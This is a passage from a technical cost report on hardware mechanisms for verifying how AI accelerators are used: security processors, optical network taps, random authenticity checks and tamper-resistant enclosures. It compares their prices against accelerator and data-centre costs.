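### Replacing a part the server already needs

Petrie and Aarne suggest repurposing or replacing the network card or the server-management module. The module they have in mind follows a standard called DC-SCM, which puts the management chip on a removable board. If a security processor replaces one of these parts, the added cost is:

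price of the new part − price of the old part + integration

The table applies this to a ConnectX-8 that sells for $2,080, assuming $300 per card for drivers, installation and testing in each server model.

| Replacement card | Cost to the buyer | Old card | Integration | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom chip, 100,000 made and sold at cost | $2,040 | $2,080 | $300 | $260 |
| Priced like the cheapest BlueField-3 | $3,505 | $2,080 | $300 | $1,725 |
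| FPGA, 10,000 made and sold at cost | $9,900 | $2,080 | $300 | $8,120 |

The $2,040 for the custom chip is the upper estimate from section 3, which assumes $100 million of engineering. But a replacement must also do everything the old card did. If that raised the engineering budget to $300 million, the added cost would rise from $260 to $2,260. A simpler custom device in the cable, which leaves the existing network card in place, would cost about $1,350 at the same volume in the middle case. Replacement is therefore cheaper only if the developer can reuse most of an existing card design.

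Replacing a card also saves less in existing servers, because their owners have already paid for the old one. If they could resell it for half of $2,080, the added cost in every row would rise by $1,040.

Loading new firmware onto the existing card would avoid the hardware cost. But on a ConnectX-8, Nvidia would have to sign that firmware, so the other parties would depend on Nvidia for both the chip and its firmware.

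The management module would probably be cheaper to replace because it does not need fast links, and one module serves a whole server. If a $400 secure module replaced a $150 ordinary one and integration cost $50, the extra $300 would come to about $38 for each of eight accelerators. These prices are invented, but doubling the price of the new module would add only $50 per accelerator.

The module is not on the links between accelerators, so it could not encrypt or block their traffic by itself. It could hold the keys and apply the rules while the network card encrypted the traffic, but the parties would still have to trust the card.

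### Taps at the edge of the data centre

A network tap copies the traffic on a link. In Cankaya's design, the tap turns the copied data into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. It sends the hash and the time to the verifier, the party checking compliance, while the owner keeps the original data. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the owner must submit the matching data to a secure facility. The facility repeats the computation and checks it against what the owner declared.

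Cankaya uses figures from the AI developer DeepSeek to estimate the traffic from a unit of 256 Hopper accelerators in 32 servers. The unit produces about 385,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. With formatting, each token takes up about 250 bytes, which gives 96 MB/s, or 0.77 Gb/s. A data centre with 200,000 accelerators would have about 780 of these units and send out about 600 Gb/s.

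To be safe, Cankaya multiplies this by 100, which gives 60 Tb/s. The taps would then need about 150 FPGAs and 300 transceivers, the modules that convert electrical signals to light and back:

150 × $5,000 + 300 × $450 = $885,000

That is $4.43 per accelerator. Without the factor of 100, two FPGAs and four transceivers would be enough, at about 6 cents per accelerator.

Most of the saving comes from the small amount of traffic. Even with the factor of 100, each accelerator accounts for only 0.3 Gb/s at the edge, compared with 800 Gb/s at its own network port. Hashing saves much less. Cankaya estimates that reading and hashing 400 Gb/s would use up to about 130,000 lookup tables, a quarter of those on an FPGA with 522,720. The ccAI design from section 4, scaled to the same speed, would use about 226,000.

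Other parts of the system would cost more than the taps:

- **Storage.** At 96 MB/s, the owner would have to keep about 12 TB per accelerator each year. At an assumed $15 per terabyte, that would cost about $180, although most of the data are repetitive formatting that should compress well.
- **Checking.** The draft proposal *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* considers using 100 accelerators to check the work of 200,000. They would produce mathematical proofs that declared models gave the recorded answers. If a day's proofs all passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the work broke the rules. At Colossus 1's cost of about $46,500 per accelerator, including the building, this would add $23 for each accelerator checked. The proof speed comes from a small model, and the draft expects one 100 times larger to need ten times as many accelerators.
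- **Failures.** Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 accelerators could earn $100,000 a day. An hour's outage would cost $16 per accelerator, almost four times the price of the tap, so installing a spare is clearly worthwhile.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a more secure version called the Secure Gateway Device. It receives and resends all traffic between the data centre and the outside world, preferably at a point where the data are unencrypted. The device puts random values in the packet header fields that senders can choose freely, such as port numbers, because the owner could otherwise hide messages there. To prevent either side from choosing these values, each side's number generator commits to a value before either reveals its own. The device also changes the packets' timing, which could carry hidden messages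 too.

After cleaning the headers, the device hashes the contents and sends the hashes to the verifier over an optical fibre. A splitter, a simple component that diverts some of the light, gives the owner a copy of everything the verifier receives. The owner can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else has leaked. Neither side has to trust the other's processors, so they don't need to find an FPGA maker that both trust.

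Cankaya and colleagues give no price per device, but they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, with relatively cheap parts. At the rate used in this report, five engineers working for six months would cost $750,000, or $3.75 per accelerator at a site with 200,000 accelerators. A version that could withstand attacks by a state would cost more.

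They suggest that large sites might use one device per pod. If each device needed four FPGAs and eight transceivers at the prices above, it would cost $23,600. That is $92 per accelerator for a pod of 256, or about $6 for a pod of 4,000.

### Taps inside the data centre

Training traffic stays inside the data centre, so a verifier needs taps there too to check it. Cankaya proposes a splitter on each of the 256 fibres that link a 256-accelerator unit to other units. An optical switch would connect one randomly chosen fibre at a time to an FPGA, which would record about 0.01% of the traffic. The switch would cost $10,000 to $15,000 and the FPGA $5,000. Cankaya's upper estimate, including splitters and other parts, is $25,000 per unit, or $98 per accelerator.

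A small sample can still reveal a large hidden training run, as with the random rechecks in section 2. Each recorded piece should match a declared computation. If 1% of the pieces came from undeclared work, checking 300 random pieces would find at least one of those 95% of the time.

Taps on the storage network would show which models and datasets the accelerators load. This traffic comes in bursts, so several units could share processors sized for about twice the average. Cankaya budgets $15,000 to $30,000 per unit for FPGAs and $20,000 to $30,000 for optical receivers, a total of $35,000 to $60,000.

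Some sites would also have to replace their transceivers. Splitters work best on single-mode fibre, which carries light along one path. The cheaper multimode fibre used for many short links has too little signal to spare. Cankaya estimates that choosing suitable transceivers for the accelerator network would add about 0.1% to the cost of a new data centre, while replacing them later would add about 1%. The note's inputs give a similar figure for replacement, since 256 twin transceivers per unit at $585 each would cost about $150,000, or 1.25% of Cankaya's $12 million unit.

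| Tap or upgrade | Cost per 256 accelerators | Cost per accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre edge, with 100 times the estimated traffic | $1,130 | $4 |
| Between units, random sample | $25,000 | $98 |
| Storage network | $35,000–$60,000 | $137–$234 |
| New transceivers, storage network | $37,000 | $146 |
| New transceivers, accelerator network | $150,000 | $585 |

Cankaya's appendix estimates that the storage taps cost 0.6% to 0.75% of the unit's price, excluding new transceivers. Without transceivers, however, the listed parts add up to only 0.3% to 0.5%, which matches the range in the note's main text. The appendix figure therefore appears to include new transceivers.

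The three types of tap together would cost about $240 to $340 per accelerator with suitable fibre, or about $970 to $1,070 with both sets of new transceivers. The higher range is more than the $700 of parts in a custom interlock, but the taps would need less engineering because most of their components are already on sale.

Diverting light to the taps also weakens the main signal. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centres showing that some links already receive much less light than others, and expects even a small loss to increase failures. The taps receive only 5% to 10% of the light, which may be enough for a sensitive receiver at 400 Gb/s, but faster links would probably need amplifiers.

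Supply could be a tighter limit than cost. Fitting taps between units for 15 million accelerators would take about 58,600 optical switches, one for every 256 accelerators. The industry made about 10,000 such switches in 2023, and Cankaya cites a forecast of just over 50,000 for 2029. Cankaya's appendix says 390,600 switches would be needed, but that number corresponds to 100 million accelerators.

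These taps work by splitting light, so they can't be used on NVLink in an NVL72, which runs over copper. Tapping NVLink there would need a modified switch chip or a retimer that could copy the signal. Both require a chipmaker's help, and Cankaya expects at least a year before manufacturing could begin.

### Random checks instead of encryption

Petrie and Aarne also consider random authenticity checks as an alternative to encrypting everything. For example, the processors at both ends of a link could use a shared secret number to select the same packets, compute a tag for each one, and compare the tags. Data from an unapproved device would have no matching tag.

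Checking one packet in 10,000 would be enough to catch large transfers. A gigabyte fills about 244,000 packets of 4,096 bytes, so the processors would check about 24 of them on average. The chance of checking none would be less than one in a billion. A 1 MB transfer would go unchecked about 98% of the time. The checks could detect someone moving a large model or most training data, but would often miss short instructions and answers.

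An FPGA would benefit most from only checking samples and leaving out encryption. The packet handlers that do the encryption take up most of ccAI's logic, so a design without them might fit on a much cheaper chip. It could also save up to about 18 W of the 54 W estimated for an 800 Gb/s port. A custom chip would save only about $1, because its encryption engines occupy 3 to 6 mm².

Random checks give a weaker guarantee than encryption. Encryption stops unapproved accelerators from using the data at all, while random checks detect the transfer only after it has happened, and someone would then have to decide how to respond.

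### When the boundary is enough

All these cheaper devices can check fewer things than a processor on each accelerator can. A device at the edge cannot count an accelerator's operations, so it cannot enforce flexHEG's limit on the computation used to make a model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that bandwidth limits cannot reveal which of two models is answering requests, or prevent training that fits inside one group. The limits may also miss reinforcement learning, a training method that consists largely of inference.

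This problem will grow as more accelerators share a rack. Cankaya writes that Nvidia's planned NVL576 could train a model at today's frontier within a single rack, where neither edge devices nor optical taps would detect the traffic between accelerators.

Some rules, however, can be checked at the boundary alone. To check that a site runs only approved models, the verifier needs to know the inputs and whether the answers are consistent with those models. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* suggests that a few hundred accelerators can form a suitable group for this check. At Cankaya's prices, one FPGA and two transceivers shared by 256 accelerators would cost $23 per accelerator. According to the draft, checking training would require either a boundary around the whole training cluster or additional taps on the internal networks.

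Edge taps can also make secret training less useful, even though they cannot observe it. Cankaya guesses that strict formatting rules could reduce hidden communication from a site of 100,000 accelerators to about 100 bits per second. At that speed, a 1 TB model would take about 2,500 years to smuggle out. By comparison, 0.1% of the site's normal output is at least 1.6 Mb/s, and a hidden channel of 1.6 Mb/s could carry the model out in 58 days. Cankaya calls measuring this channel the most important open question for edge taps.

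A boundary device also protects only the site where it is installed. If the owner moves an accelerator elsewhere, the device stays behind, whereas a processor sealed in with the accelerator would move with it. Edge taps therefore depend on cameras and inspections to detect missing accelerators and hidden connections. Cankaya's estimates exclude this physical security. If it cost $5 million a year for a site with 200,000 accelerators, it would add $125 per accelerator over five years, or 28 times the cost of the taps.

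## What share of an accelerator's price would it add?

A custom chip on the host link or at the network port would add about 4% to the price of a $40,000 accelerator, if the developer made 100,000 devices. An FPGA would add 16% on the host link and 24% at the network port. These are middle estimates that include engineering and five years of power. The percentages are less than half as large when calculated against the cost of the whole data centre.

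### What an accelerator costs

Nvidia publishes no list prices for its current accelerators, so these figures come from executives' remarks, analysts and press reports. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $26,000 in 2025, down from $30,000 in 2023. In March 2024, Nvidia's chief executive gave a range of $30,000 to $40,000 for the B200, the standard Blackwell accelerator. Epoch AI estimates $33,000 to $42,000 for the GB200, which comes with Nvidia's own host processor, and $38,000 to $49,000 for the GB300, which has more memory. The $40,000 used in earlier examples falls within all three Blackwell ranges.

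Rubin costs more, and the bank Morgan Stanley estimates its price at $55,000 per accelerator in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. The research firm Bernstein used the same price in June 2026, as 卜 reports in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. But Bernstein lists high-bandwidth memory separately, at about $15,000 per accelerator, so a Rubin accelerator with its memory may cost about $70,000.

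Morgan Stanley's figures for the previous generation fit this reading. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* gives about $2.5 million for the 72 accelerators in a B300 rack, or $35,000 each. Adding 288 GB of memory at $15 per gigabyte brings the price of each to $39,000, within Epoch AI's range for the GB300.

Most new accelerators come in racks, whose price also covers host processors, switches, storage and cooling. Morgan Stanley estimates about $4 million for a GB300 rack and $7.8 million for a Rubin rack. PC Gamer points out that these are the prices cloud companies pay, not Nvidia's own costs. Bernstein considers the Rubin figure out of date because memory prices have risen, and estimates $9.1 million.

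Other estimates differ by more. A source told Tom's Hardware that a GB300 rack costs $6 million to $6.5 million. A lower figure is more convincing, because Apple reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million per rack. *ИИ-стойка Nvidia Rubin Ultra будет стоить около 21 млн долларов* (MPAK, 2026) reports $6 million to $9 million for a Rubin rack and about $21 million for a later Rubin Ultra rack.

The broadest measure is the cost of a complete data centre. Bernstein estimates $47.3 billion for one that uses a gigawatt of power and holds 3,557 Rubin racks:

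$47.3 billion ÷ (3,557 × 72) = $185,000 per accelerator

The figure for Blackwell is $40.5 billion per gigawatt. Dividing Bernstein's figure for computing power per gigawatt by its figure for computing power per rack gives about 5,930 racks per gigawatt. At that number of racks, $40.5 billion is equivalent to $95,000 per accelerator.

The other extreme is what Nvidia pays to make the chip. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the memory at $2,900, the packaging at $1,100, packaging failures at about $1,000 and the logic dies at $900. The total of about $6,400 excludes research, software, servers and networks. Later chips probably cost more to make. Memory grew from about half of the component cost of leading AI chips in early 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*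 (2026).

### The combined estimate

The table below adds up the parts, five years of power and a share of the engineering cost. Its middle and extreme values come from the earlier sections, with these additions:

- **Power.** The low and middle totals use section 6's $6.40 and $12 per watt over five years. The high total uses $21, from Bernstein's $15 billion per gigawatt for buildings and equipment and a high electricity price of $0.15 per kilowatt-hour.
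- **Network port.** The custom chip's one-off cost includes the extra $15 million from section 5, and the device connects to the server by copper cable.
- **Scale-up links.** The custom chip for Blackwell's NVLink costs $80, $150 or $250 to make and $50 million, $100 million or $210 million to develop. These are assumptions. The FPGA row leaves out the boards and uses the engineering budget of the simpler host-link device, so it is a minimum.
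- **Shared devices.** A host-link device that serves eight accelerators has half the parts cost per accelerator, as in section 7. A device that serves a rack of 72 has a single 800 Gb/s port.

Figures are in dollars per accelerator, with the range from low to high in brackets. The columns give the number of accelerators covered.

| Device | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million | Share of $40,000, at 100,000 |
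|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host link, custom chip | 5,900 (2,500–14,200) | 1,400 (500–3,800) | 1,000 (300–2,800) | 3.6% (1.3–9.6%) |
| Host link, FPGA | 7,400 (2,800–16,100) | 6,300 (2,400–13,800) | 6,200 (2,400–13,500) | 16% (6–34%) |
| Network port, custom chip | 7,400 (4,000–15,500) | 1,600 (700–3,900) | 1,000 (300–2,700) | 3.9% (1.7–9.7%) |
| Network port, FPGA | 10,600 (3,000–23,500) | 9,400 (2,600–21,200) | 9,300 (2,500–20,900) | 24% (6–53%) |
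| NVLink, custom chip | 12,100 (5,800–27,000) | 3,100 (1,300–8,100) | 2,200 (800–6,200) | 7.8% (3.2–20%) |
| NVLink, FPGAs | 52,200 (13,900–144,600) | 51,100 (13,500–142,300) | 50,900 (13,500–142,100) | 128% (34–356%) |
| Host link, custom chip shared by 8 | 5,600 (2,400–13,200) | 1,100 (400–2,900) | 600 (200–1,800) | 2.7% (1.0–7.2%) |
| Network port, custom chip shared by 72 | 6,500 (3,700–13,000) | 660 (370–1,330) | 80 (40–170) | 1.7% (0.9–3.3%) |
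| Network port, FPGA shared by 72 | 1,400 (500–2,900) | 250 (80–550) | 140 (40–320) | 0.6% (0.2–1.4%) |

The low total uses the lowest value for every input and the high total uses the highest, so the true cost is unlikely to be near either end. The custom host-link chip runs at PCIe 6.0 speed and the host-link FPGA at PCIe 5.0, so the two devices are not quite equivalent.

The table omits a shared FPGA on the host link and a shared device on NVLink because sharing would save little in either case. Even if accelerators shared everything except the custom chip, the middle estimate for NVLink would fall by only $660, from 7.8% to 6.1% of the accelerator's price.

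The cheapest option in the table is an FPGA that serves a whole rack, but it misses all traffic between accelerators in that rack. To cover 10,000 accelerators, the developer would need only 139 of these devices, so it would pay more for parts than the table assumes. Doubling the price of the parts would still add only $120 per accelerator.

Each row covers one kind of link. Using custom chips on all three kinds of link would cost about $6,100 per accelerator at 100,000 accelerators, or 15% of the accelerator's price. The developer could probably reduce this by reusing the guarantee-processor block and much of the software in all three designs.

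### Which input matters most

The price of the FPGA matters far more than any other input on the FPGA route, while the number of devices matters most for a custom chip. The next table varies one input at a time for the host link and keeps the others at their middle values, with 100,000 devices unless noted.

| Input | Range | Change in cost | Share of $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the FPGA | $2,000–$10,000 | $8,000 | 20 points |
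| Number of custom chips made | 10,000–1 million | $4,940 | 12 points |
| Board, connectors, assembly and other parts | $230–$1,800 | $1,570 | 4 points |
| Custom chip's one-off engineering cost | $22–115 million | $930 | 2.3 points |
| Custom chip's power | $80–$760 | $680 | 1.7 points |
| Cost of making the custom chip | $11–$117 | $106 | 0.3 points |

A single volume quote for a suitable FPGA would therefore remove most of the uncertainty about the FPGA route. A quote could not do the same for the custom chip, because the number of devices depends on how many accelerators an agreement covers. A more precise estimate of silicon cost would make almost no difference.

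All these figures are based on the developer selling at cost. If Nvidia fitted the device and charged its usual margin, the buyer would pay much more. At a 75% gross margin, the $700 of parts in a custom host-link device would sell for $2,800, or 7% of the accelerator's price. Epoch AI makes a similar calculation for the H200, whose extra memory cost Nvidia about $1,000 and would have raised the price by about $4,000 at the same margin.

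### The same device, divided by something else

The share can vary by a factor of almost 30, depending on which of the costs given above we divide by. The table below uses the middle cost of a network-port device when 100,000 are made, which is $1,550 for a custom chip and $9,440 for an FPGA. A Rubin accelerator would need two such devices, which would double the percentages in the Rubin rows.

| Denominator | Per accelerator | Custom chip | FPGA |
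|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of making a B200 | $6,400 | 24% | 147% |
| H100, 2025 price | $26,000 | 6.0% | 36% |
| B200 price | $30,000–$40,000 | 3.9–5.2% | 24–31% |
| GB300 price | $38,000–$49,000 | 3.2–4.1% | 19–25% |
| GB300 rack | $55,600 | 2.8% | 17% |
| Rubin price | $55,000–$70,000 | 2.2–2.8% | 13–17% |
| Blackwell data centre | $95,000 | 1.6% | 9.9% |
| Rubin rack | $108,000–$126,000 | 1.2–1.4% | 7.5–8.7% |
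| Rubin data centre | $185,000 | 0.8% | 5.1% |

The top row is misleading because it includes engineering and power in the device's cost but not in the accelerator's. In manufacturing costs alone, the parts of a custom device come to about $700, or 11% of the cost of making a B200. The security chip itself costs $39, or 0.6%.

The data-centre rows are the most relevant to a buyer deciding whether to accept the device, because the buyer also pays for the server, network and building that an accelerator needs.

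### How much would buyers tolerate?

The only published limits are a rough guess by Petrie and Aarne, who offer no measurements to support it. They suggest that a cost increase of 1–2% might be tolerable in typical circumstances, 5% if regulation required it, and 20% if there were high-level buy-in. They don't specify what the percentages are a share of, although the design goal on cost refers to the total cost of the data centre.

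| Limit | Of a $40,000 accelerator | Of $95,000 in a Blackwell data centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2%, typical circumstances | $400–$800 | $950–$1,900 |
| 5%, required by regulation | $2,000 | $4,750 |
| 20%, high-level buy-in | $8,000 | $19,000 |

At 100,000 devices, a custom chip on the host link or network port costs $1,400 to $1,600 in the middle case. That is tolerable even in typical circumstances when compared with the cost of the data centre, but would require a regulation when compared with the price of the accelerator alone. A custom chip on NVLink costs $3,100, which would require a regulation when compared with the data centre and high-level buy-in when compared with the accelerator.

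An FPGA on the host link would need high-level buy-in whether its cost is compared with the price of the accelerator or of the data centre. An FPGA at the network port costs more than 20% of the accelerator's price but only about 10% of the data centre's. FPGAs on NVLink exceed every cost limit.

The share depends as much on production volume as on the choice of denominator. If the developer made only 10,000 custom chips for the host link, each device would cost $5,900. That is 6% of the data centre's cost per accelerator, just above the limit for a regulation. A small pilot would therefore need a sponsor willing to pay more than a normal buyer would.

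Petrie and Aarne's limits apply to the whole flexHEG system, including the enclosure, so the processor can't use the entire allowance. A custom host-link device would leave about $560 for everything else under a limit of 5% of the accelerator's price, and about $3,300 under a limit of 5% of the data centre's cost.

Recent memory prices suggest that buyers can absorb an increase of more than 5%. Bernstein expects the price of memory in a Rubin accelerator to rise from about $17 per gigabyte to about $53 by 2027. For 288 GB, that adds roughly $10,500 per accelerator, more than the middle cost of an FPGA at the network port, without making the accelerator any faster. Bernstein still thinks the racks are worth buying.

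This is encouraging, but every buyer of a Rubin accelerator faces the same memory prices, whereas a security processor that only some countries or companies had to install would put them at a disadvantage.

### The cost of slowing the accelerator

A 1% slowdown wastes about 1% of what the accelerator cost, or $400 for a $40,000 accelerator. It also wastes about 1% of what the surrounding server, network and building cost, so $950 is a better figure for Blackwell.

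The lost work costs more than the device when:

slowdown > cost of the device ÷ capital cost per accelerator

For the custom chip on the host link, this happens at a slowdown of 3.6% if only the accelerator counts and 1.5% if the whole data centre does. For the FPGA, it happens at 16% and 6.6% respectively.

The largest slowdown the ccAI team reported for its FPGA device was 5.67%. A slowdown of that size would waste $2,300 of an accelerator's cost, or $5,400 of the data centre's cost per accelerator. Both amounts are more than the cost of the custom device but less than the cost of the FPGA device.

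Even a device with no design faults could cause a loss of this size if it ran at half the link's speed. Suppose a Blackwell accelerator spends 2% of its time waiting for data from its host. Fitting an FPGA that supports only PCIe 5.0 would double the waiting time, and each job would take 2% longer. The owner would lose $800 to $1,900, on top of the price of the FPGA.

By the same arithmetic, a slowdown of 0.1% in a one-gigawatt Rubin data centre would waste about $47 million, almost as much as the $50 million it would take to develop a custom chip for the host link. A developer with customers of that size should therefore be willing to spend millions of dollars on engineering to remove a delay that is barely measurable on one accelerator.

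Valuing lost work at its capital cost could understate the loss when computing power is scarce. According to 卜, the AI company Anthropic has had to turn away customers and revenue because it lacked computing power. A company in that position loses the income from each lost hour, which can be well above the hardware's cost for that hour. An owner with idle accelerators would lose much less.

### What the price leaves out

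The most important missing cost is the tamper-resistant enclosure. Petrie and Aarne consider an enclosure that shows signs of tampering sufficient for verifying past work. To guarantee future behaviour, the enclosure must also permanently disable the accelerator before an attacker can get at the keys. This requires sensors, a backup power source or something similar, and a way to make the chip unusable.

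A limited search found no published cost per enclosure. The nearest figure is a development budget from IFP, a Washington think tank, which proposes a three-year programme of around $30 million to develop a guarantee processor and an anti-tamper enclosure to the mature prototype stage, after which industry would take over. Spread over 100,000 accelerators, that is $300 each. Part of this money would pay for processor design that the table already includes, so adding the full $300 would count some work twice. The budget also excludes the cost of producing the enclosures.

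Several running costs are missing too.

- **Installation.** Someone has to fit and test each device. In a data centre already in use, the accelerators stop earning money while this happens.
- **Inspection.** Auditors would scan sample chips, check seals and look for accelerators that had gone missing. Bernstein says that even the largest data centres need only eight to ten staff. Ten full-time inspectors would double that number, but at $300,000 a year each they would add only about $60 per accelerator over five years in a one-gigawatt Rubin data centre.
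- **Key management.** The parties must keep a register of every device's public key. Petrie and Aarne want a device to accept new rules only if enough of the named stakeholders have signed them. Each stakeholder would need staff and secure equipment for signing, and a procedure for urgent repairs.
- **False alarms.** An enclosure that disables the accelerator by mistake destroys $40,000 of equipment. One such mistake per thousand accelerators would add $40 to the average cost of each.
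- **Failures.** Section 6 estimated that failed interlocks could waste about $1,140 of each accelerator's value in a synchronised cluster of 100,000. That would nearly double the cost of a custom host-link device.

These costs affect the total more than the choice between an FPGA and a custom chip, because each is similar for both. The exception is that guarding the NVLink connections with FPGAs takes more parts, so more can fail.

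### Would it be cheaper inside the accelerator?

Security logic inside the accelerator could cost a few dollars in silicon. Ansari describes a design by Petrie that scatters small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Each block holds a usage allowance that falls as the accelerator works. When the allowance runs out, the block switches off logic the accelerator needs until the block receives a new licence with a valid digital signature.

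Putting 10,000 blocks on a chip would take at most 400 million transistors, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The same share of the $900 that Nvidia pays for a B200's logic dies would be $4.50. The parts for a custom host-link device cost about 150 times as much.

The external device does more for that money. Petrie's blocks measure and license the accelerator's use, but they don't encrypt its traffic, check where data came from or recheck its calculations. Building a full guarantee processor into the accelerator would take more silicon than Petrie's blocks, but it would still save the cost of a separate package and board.

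If the security logic is spread across the chip, an attacker would have to disable thousands of separate blocks to free the accelerator, but Ansari points out that the blocks are exposed across the chip's surface, with no single protected boundary. A single processor in an enclosure is easier to protect physically, but an attacker has to defeat only one device. Petrie and Aarne add that logic spread deep inside an accelerator is hard for outsiders to audit and hard to move to another maker's chip. They suggest putting it in a dedicated block whose design the maker could publish.

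An even cheaper option is to adapt counters already on the chip to report or limit use. The H100 has counters that track its operations and the traffic on its links. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined opponent, because engineers designed the counters for finding faults and firmware can access them.

Silicon for security logic inside the accelerator is cheap, but price isn't the only consideration, because only the accelerator's maker can add that logic. Nvidia would have to agree to change a proprietary design, and the other parties would have to trust what it built. Ansari relays an estimate that, after development, it would take another four years for enough accelerators to have the new logic.

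Built-in logic also would not cover accelerators that are already in use. Through October 2025, Nvidia had sold about four million Hopper and three million Blackwell accelerators outside China, according to figures from its chief executive that Epoch AI cites. If all seven million had a suitable network port, fitting each with a custom device at the million-unit price would cost about $7 billion, or roughly 3% of what buyers paid for the accelerators. An agreement covering these accelerators would need external devices at first, even if owners later replaced the accelerators with models that had the logic built in.
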